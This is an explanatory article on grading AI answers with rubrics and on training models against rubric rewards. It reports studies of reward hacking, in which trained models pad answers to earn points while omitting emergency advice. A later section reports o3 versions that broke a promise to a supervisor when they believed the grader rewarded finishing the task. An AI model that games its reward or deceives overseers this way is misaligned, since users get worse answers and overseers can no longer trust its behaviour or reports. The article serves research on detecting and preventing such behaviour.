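The simplest remedy is to add an option such as "maybe" and tell graders to use it whenever both "yes" and "no" are reasonable, so they don't have to resolve the doubt in their own way. Where that isn't possible, graders can mark every rating they consider reasonable, although this takes people more effort. A developer who already has a large set of forced choices can collect both forced choices and these multiple-answer ratings on a small sample. In Guerdan and colleagues' experiments, a sample of 100 worked almost as well as full information.

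### Comparing the options

When a rubric doesn't settle a verdict, its author has five main options:

| Option | Consistency | Arbitrariness | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declare weights | High: the same criterion verdicts always give the same result | High unless someone can justify the weights | Work in advance, then almost nothing |
| Add an interpretive rule | Usually better, but it varies by rule | Depends on the reason for preferring that reading | A longer prompt, and tests for each rule |
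| Abstain | High if the judge can recognise a conflict | Low: nobody adds a premise | Some answers get no verdict |
| Report a range | High, given the same limits on the weights | Low if those limits have a reason | The reader may still have to choose |
| Refer to a person | Depends on the people | Low if they know the purpose and give reasons | The highest per case |

Pan and colleagues measured some of these drawbacks on HUMAINE, a dataset in which people compared two chatbots on four criteria and also chose an overall winner. The study used only these human verdicts and had no AI judge. The Pareto rule settled 78.0 percent of 30,425 comparisons. When the rule gave a winner and the person had also chosen one, the two winners differed only 0.9 percent of the time. Abstaining whenever the rule did not settle the comparison would leave more than a fifth of comparisons without a winner, although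 some of those were exact ties.

The researchers then required each criterion to carry between 20 and 40 percent of the weight. This settles every conflict in which three criteria favour one chatbot and one favours the other. Even if the lone criterion has the maximum weight, the other three total 60 percent and win by 20 points. When two criteria oppose one and the fourth is tied, each side could have 40 percent, so the conflict remains unsettled. The limits settled another 756 comparisons, but the result contradicted the person's choice in 3.9 percent of those where the person had chosen a winner.

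Limits on the weights can also protect a criterion that matters more than the rest. In another version, safety could carry up to 55 percent of the weight. Three criteria could no longer outweigh safety, because together they might have only 45 percent. This version left 238 more conflicts unsettled than the first but contradicted people 14 fewer times, a trade that a hospital might well accept.

If a rubric's author can't state limits on the weights, a developer can try to infer them from the author's choices between sample answers. Pan and colleagues tried this with 80 of the people in MultiPref, using up to four difficult choices from each. For two people, no set of weights fitted their choices. For the rest, the inferred limits settled a few more comparisons, but 16 of the 106 new verdicts that could be checked were wrong. Four choices are apparently too few to show reliably how a person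 would handle other conflicts.

A range preserves more information than abstaining. In the travel example, the judge could score both answers at 30 to 70 percent, and a reader who cares mostly about brevity would know that the choice depends on the weights. But a range is little help to a program that must show the user one answer.

A judge's abstentions can also help the rubric's author, because they tend to cluster on a few criteria. When Rao and Callison-Burch let judges decline to grade, 31 of the Decider's 36 abstentions on graded scales fell on three criteria. Rewriting those three would probably do more good than revising the whole rubric. Testing such a judge against human labels can be unfair, though. The people who labelled one of the datasets could not abstain, so the judge's abstentions there could never match their labels.

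People need to review only some of the cases that a judge finds difficult. In HUMAINE, weighting the four criteria equally and choosing whichever response led, however narrowly, produced 26,710 verdicts, of which 487 differed from the person's choice. About 8 percent of the verdicts were conflicts that the 20-to-40-percent limits would have left undecided, and these contained 54 percent of the errors. A person who reviewed only these conflicts would therefore see more than half of the errors, though they might not correct them all.

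A reviewer's decision can also settle later cases if someone records it and the reason for it. The Thai examiners, for example, could have decided once how to mark the missing citation they disagreed about, applied that decision to all three disputed answers, and added it to the marking regulation for the next exam.

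## What happens when models are trained to satisfy the criteria?

A model that developers train on rubric scores can learn to exploit gaps in the rubric.

### How verdicts become a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 20,000 medical questions and, separately, on about 20,000 science questions. A stronger model first wrote 7 to 20 criteria for each question, guided by a reference answer. In the basic version, training then repeats four steps:

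1. The model writes 16 answers to the same question.
2. A judge, GPT-4o-mini, decides whether each answer meets each criterion.
3. A program turns the verdicts on each answer into a reward.
4. An update makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets:

$$r=\frac{\sum_j w_j z_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

As before, *z* is 1 for "met" and 0 for "not met". The weight *w* is 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for avoiding a common mistake. The update depends on each answer's advantage, which is the answer's reward minus the average reward for all answers to that question, divided by the standard deviation of those rewards.

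Suppose the model writes four answers for the parent whose child has bumped his head:

| Answer | Says when to seek emergency care (1.0) | Says to watch him for a day (0.7) | Suggests a cold pack (0.3) | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | met | met | met | 1.00 | +1.39 |
| B | met | not met | met | 0.65 | +0.25 |
| C | not met | met | met | 0.50 | −0.25 |
| D | not met | not met | met | 0.15 | −1.39 |

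The model becomes more likely to write answers like A and less likely to write answers like D. All four answers suggest a cold pack, so the cold-pack criterion has no effect on the update. When every answer to a question gets full marks, the model has nothing to learn from the rubric. At one point in a training run in *OPD Before RL* (2026), every answer got full marks on 41.2 percent of questions.

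Gunjal and colleagues compared their method with training on a judge's plain score from 1 to 10. Their best version did up to 31 percent better on HealthBench and 7 percent better on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. In that version, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall score, so these gains did not come from the weighted sum. GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench answers, so some of that gain may come from learning to write answers that GPT-4o-mini scores highly. The GPQA-Diamond gain is harder to explain that way, because those questions have an answer key.

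Criteria written for each question worked better than a fixed list of general criteria, such as "response is concise". In a separate experiment on HealthBench questions, model-written rubrics led to a score of 35.9 percent when the model writing them had reference answers and 32.0 percent when it did not.

### Learning the criterion instead of the quality

Suppose the hospital notices that careful answers tend to cite sources, and adds the criterion "Cites at least three sources". Before training, 20 of its chatbot's 100 answers meet the criterion. Of those 20, 16 (80 percent) are accurate, compared with 40 (50 percent) of the other 80, so at this point the criterion is a useful sign of accuracy.

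Training then rewards any answer with three sources. The easiest way to get the reward is to attach sources to the answers the model would have written anyway. If the model learns to do this, all 100 answers meet the criterion, but only 56 are accurate, the same number as before. This is reward hacking, in which a model earns more reward without doing more of what its developers wanted.

The number three is arbitrary, but requiring a different number would have failed in the same way. "Each source supports the advice it is attached to" would be a better criterion, although the judge would have to read the sources to apply it.

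If the hospital uses a vague criterion, such as whether an answer "sounds caring", the judge has to decide what counts as caring, and the model learns whatever the judge happens to favour. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested this by adding a known bias to the reward. One judge scored answers normally, and another added a bonus for a chosen feature of wording, tone or layout. In six of eight experiments, the model learned to produce the feature while its score from the first judge levelled off or fell. In the worst case on HealthBench, the model scored 36.1, compared with 47.4 after the same training without the bonus and 42.8 before any training.

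The model tended to find the feature sooner when the feature was already more common in good answers, as the citations were in the hospital's example. Finding it took between 68 and 478 training steps. A real judge's preferences are probably weaker and more mixed than a planted bonus, so a model might take longer to find them.

*Echo-N1* (2025) describes a similar result for the vague criterion "humanlike". When a trained scoring model graded replies without seeing the rest of the conversation, the chatbot learned to sound natural but ignored logical consistency. Scoring each reply in context balanced the two better.

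### Higher scores, worse answers

Several experiments have compared a model's reward during training with an assessment it was not trained on. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade answers to a difficult part of HealthBench every 20 steps. Both judges' scores rose at first, but Claude's peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising, to 72 percent. Greater strictness alone would explain why Claude's scores were lower, but not why they fell while GPT-4o-mini's rose. In a second experiment, on science questions, Claude's score fell about 22 points from its peak.

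Mistakes by the training judge are one cause of reward hacking. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 regraded answers on the same criteria. The paper examined criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met since the previous check. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the share of these that all three panel members rejected rose from 39 to 65 percent on medical questions. With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15 and 21 percent. The training judges gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, implied something without stating it, or covered the right topic without making the required claim.

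The stronger judge did not make up for what the rubrics left out. When the panel used the rubric, it preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 percent of medical questions. Without the rubric, the same three models preferred the original model's answers on 78.4 percent. They rated the trained model's answers as more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90 percent of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, while less than 9 percent went to checking that claims were true or that unwanted content was absent. Mahmoud and colleagues had compared the panel with human experts only on individual criteria, so its overall preferences are less certain.

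Adding up points can also cause harm. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained a small model on medical rubrics and tested it on two kinds of HealthBench criteria. The conversation-specific criteria resemble those used in training. The consensus criteria were not used in training and cover things like whether the answer makes an emergency referral clear. An AI judge scored the model's answers on both.

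| Training reward | Conversation-specific criteria | Held-out consensus criteria |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum with different weights | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Weighted sum with shorter answers | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Groups rewritten with conditions for failure | 35.0 | 36.8 |

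When the reward is a weighted sum of criteria, a model can offset missing an emergency by meeting easy criteria. The researchers showed this before training by editing answers to 300 clinical cases. Mentioning a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. After training, the model answered "My baby has a fever" with more than 10,000 characters and failed both held-out criteria for the case.

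In an all-or-nothing group, a criterion earns points only if the answer also meets the others in its group. If the model meets all the others only 10 percent of the time, learning to meet one more criterion adds, on average, a tenth of the points it would if the model always met the others. Grouping recovered about a third of the loss on the held-out criteria, but the model still scored far below its level before training. The harm also depended on the task. In creative and other writing, two AI judges without a rubric almost always preferred the trained model to the original.

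### Adding criteria during training

Developers can try to fill gaps in a rubric as they appear in the model's answers. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, give the example of a question about how to test for carbon dioxide. The rubric awards points for saying that limewater turns milky. Two answers that include this get the same score, although one adds an irrelevant fact about solubility and the other usefully adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide.

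One training method compares eight pairs of answers to each question at every step. One answer in each pair comes from the current model and the other from an earlier version. Another model, o3-mini, lists differences between the answers that the rubric does not cover and turns them into new weighted criteria. After removing duplicates, the method adds about eight criteria to the human-written ones and then calculates the reward.

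| Training reward | AlpacaEval win rate | Win rate adjusted for length | GPQA-Diamond accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 30.0 | 28.2 | 34.7 |
| Judge's overall score | 42.2 | 26.9 | 34.5 |
| Fixed human-written criteria | 46.4 | 28.0 | 36.2 |
| Added criteria, compared with the original model | 54.0 | 31.5 | 37.6 |
| Added criteria, compared with the previous version | 55.0 | 30.4 | 38.1 |

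An AI judge decided the win rates, and the GPQA-Diamond column comes from separate models trained on expert science questions. The added criteria helped on all three measures, but adjusting for length removes most of the apparent gain in win rate, and all of it when the criteria are fixed. The added criteria worked better when o3-mini compared two answers than when it looked at only one (a win rate of 48.1).

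Rezaei and colleagues also prove a limit on how much an update can differ from the one a complete rubric would produce, and this limit shrinks with the total weight of the missing criteria. But the proof assumes that the criteria already in the rubric belong there. A model that writes new criteria from differences between answers can easily turn an irrelevant difference into an arbitrary requirement.

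### Weighting criteria by how well they separate answers

Another approach keeps the criteria and changes how much each verdict counts. Yazdani and colleagues use item response theory, which test designers developed to estimate a pupil's ability from questions of different difficulty. They assume that each answer has a single underlying quality *z*, and that its chance of meeting criterion *j* is

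$$P(\text{met})=\Phi\big(a_j(z-b_j)\big)$$

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, *b* is the criterion's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the criterion separates better answers from worse ones. A small network predicts *a* and *b* from the text of the question and criterion, and training updates its predictions. The reward is the value of *z* that best fits all the verdicts on an answer, starting from the assumption that most answers are near average.

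Suppose two criteria are each worth one point and have a difficulty of 0, but the first has *a* = 2 and the second has *a* = 0.5. If one answer meets only the first criterion and another meets only the second, a weighted sum gives them the same reward. If quality is assumed to follow a standard normal distribution, the first answer's estimated quality is about +0.36 and the second's is about −0.36.

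With Qwen3.5-4B, this method raised the average share of criteria met by 1.7 percentage points over the weighted sum. With two other models, the difference was between −0.2 and +0.1 points. Each result comes from one training run. The method can also choose the most informative criteria to judge first. Using half the criteria, it scored within 0.1 points of the weighted sum using all of them, so the evidence that it reduces the amount of judging is more convincing than the evidence that it improves quality.

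These results do little to show that the method prevents gaming, because the main scores measure success on the same kind of criteria as the reward. Yang and colleagues tested a simpler method, POW3R, which gives more weight to criteria on which the current answers differ. Answers can differ sharply on a criterion because some of them exploit a shortcut. Late in training, the stronger judge gave POW3R an average score of 27.0 percent, compared with 28.2 percent for training with no remedy. Yazdani and colleagues had found that POW3R beat the weighted sum by 0.9 points on the share of criteria met. The two studies used different models and judges, but together they show why a method needs to be tested on a measure other than its own reward.

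Item response theory also assumes that all the criteria measure one quality. It has no good way to handle criteria that conflict, such as giving every option and keeping the answer under 12 words.

### Keeping judges and criteria out of training

A held-out judge can catch the training judge's mistakes, but if it uses the same rubric, it will miss whatever the rubric omits. Held-out criteria can reveal those omissions, even when the training judge applies them. Developers therefore need both, along with some human verdicts, because different AI judges often make the same mistakes.

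Cost limits how often developers can make these checks. The stronger judge in Yang and colleagues' experiment cost 20 times as much as the training judge. Mahmoud and colleagues found a cheaper warning sign that needs no judge. They let the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how likely it would have been to write the same answers without it. This measure peaked within 100 training steps of the panel's score, so it could help developers decide when to stop training.

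Yang and colleagues also left out a random selection of criteria at each training step, the same ones for every answer to a question, so that a trick that satisfies one criterion isn't always rewarded. Dropping about half the criteria raised the average score from the stronger judge late in training from 28.2 to 30.1 percent in medicine and from 50.4 to 57.4 percent in science. Scores still declined after their peak, but more slowly. The best medical scores were almost the same with and without the method, at 31.5 and 31.2 percent, so stopping training at the right time would have worked about as well.

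Developers can also make the training judge stricter. In *OPD Before RL*, a judge regraded 3,082 suspicious answers and had to quote the text that supported each credit it gave, and the answers' scores fell. Requiring quotes helps when an answer claims to do more than it does, but the judge still has to recognise whether the quoted text is adequate.

A held-out check stops being independent if developers keep adjusting the training until the model passes it. They then need a new set of criteria for the final test.

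### Models that side with their grader

Training may also teach a model to work out what its grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because, whenever the grader rewards helpful behaviour, a model that aims to satisfy the grader behaves like one that aims to help its users.

To separate the two, the researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and memos. One copy learned that its grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish its coding task only by breaking that promise.

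The models were early and late versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. The table shows the share of cases in which each version broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40 percent | 24 percent |
| Late | 87 percent | 9 percent |

Before it saw any documents, the late version already broke its promise at about the higher rate, so the larger change came from believing that the grader rewarded honesty. A test on falsifying records gave a similar result. The researchers also tested harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. On average over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against users, developers or the law, though the increase was weak or uncertain on some sets.

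Højmark and colleagues tested the method on models they had trained to please a known party. It usually identified the right party, but on three of four tests its results showed a model trained to please users leaning slightly towards the grader. The researchers also considered whether the later versions of o3 had absorbed the documents better, but found that neither this nor several other explanations accounted for the trend.

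The o3 run weakens the evidence from any honesty criterion, including a held-out one. A late version of o3 might pass because it expects the grader to reward honesty, and behave differently when it expects the grader to reward something else. The run did not specifically test rubric training, so it can't show whether rubrics make reward-seeking more or less likely.

### Are clear criteria safer targets than a general score?

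Clear criteria let developers see what they are rewarding. If a chatbot's answers get longer and worse, the hospital can find the criteria that reward the extra text and change them. With a single preference score, it would have to guess the cause. Clear criteria also seem to help weaker judges. Gunjal and colleagues found that a rubric helped judges of every size pick the better of two HealthBench answers, and helped small judges most. In Rezaei and colleagues' experiments, human-written criteria led to better results than a judge's overall score on every benchmark.

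The objection to training on a list of criteria is that the model is graded on the same criteria repeatedly and can learn the easiest way to earn points on each one. A general score has no list of criteria to exploit, but a model can still exploit whatever the judge tends to favor. Earlier work found the same pattern with reward models trained on human preferences, where true quality rose and then fell as the measured reward kept rising.

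The evidence suggests that the main weakness is missing criteria and the simple adding up of verdicts, more than the clarity of the criteria. In both *Rubrics as Rewards* and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, training on one overall score from a judge that had read clear criteria produced a better model than training on a weighted sum of separate verdicts. With a single score, however, developers can no longer see how much each criterion counted, and the method recovered little of the loss on science questions.

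A criterion therefore has to meet a higher standard in training than in a benchmark. It may be enough for a benchmark criterion that good answers usually meet it and bad ones usually don't. If developers train on the criterion, it must also be hard to make a bad answer meet it without improving the answer. "Cites at least three sources" fails that test. "Names a symptom that calls for emergency care and says what to do about it" does better, because any answer that meets it gives the parent something useful.
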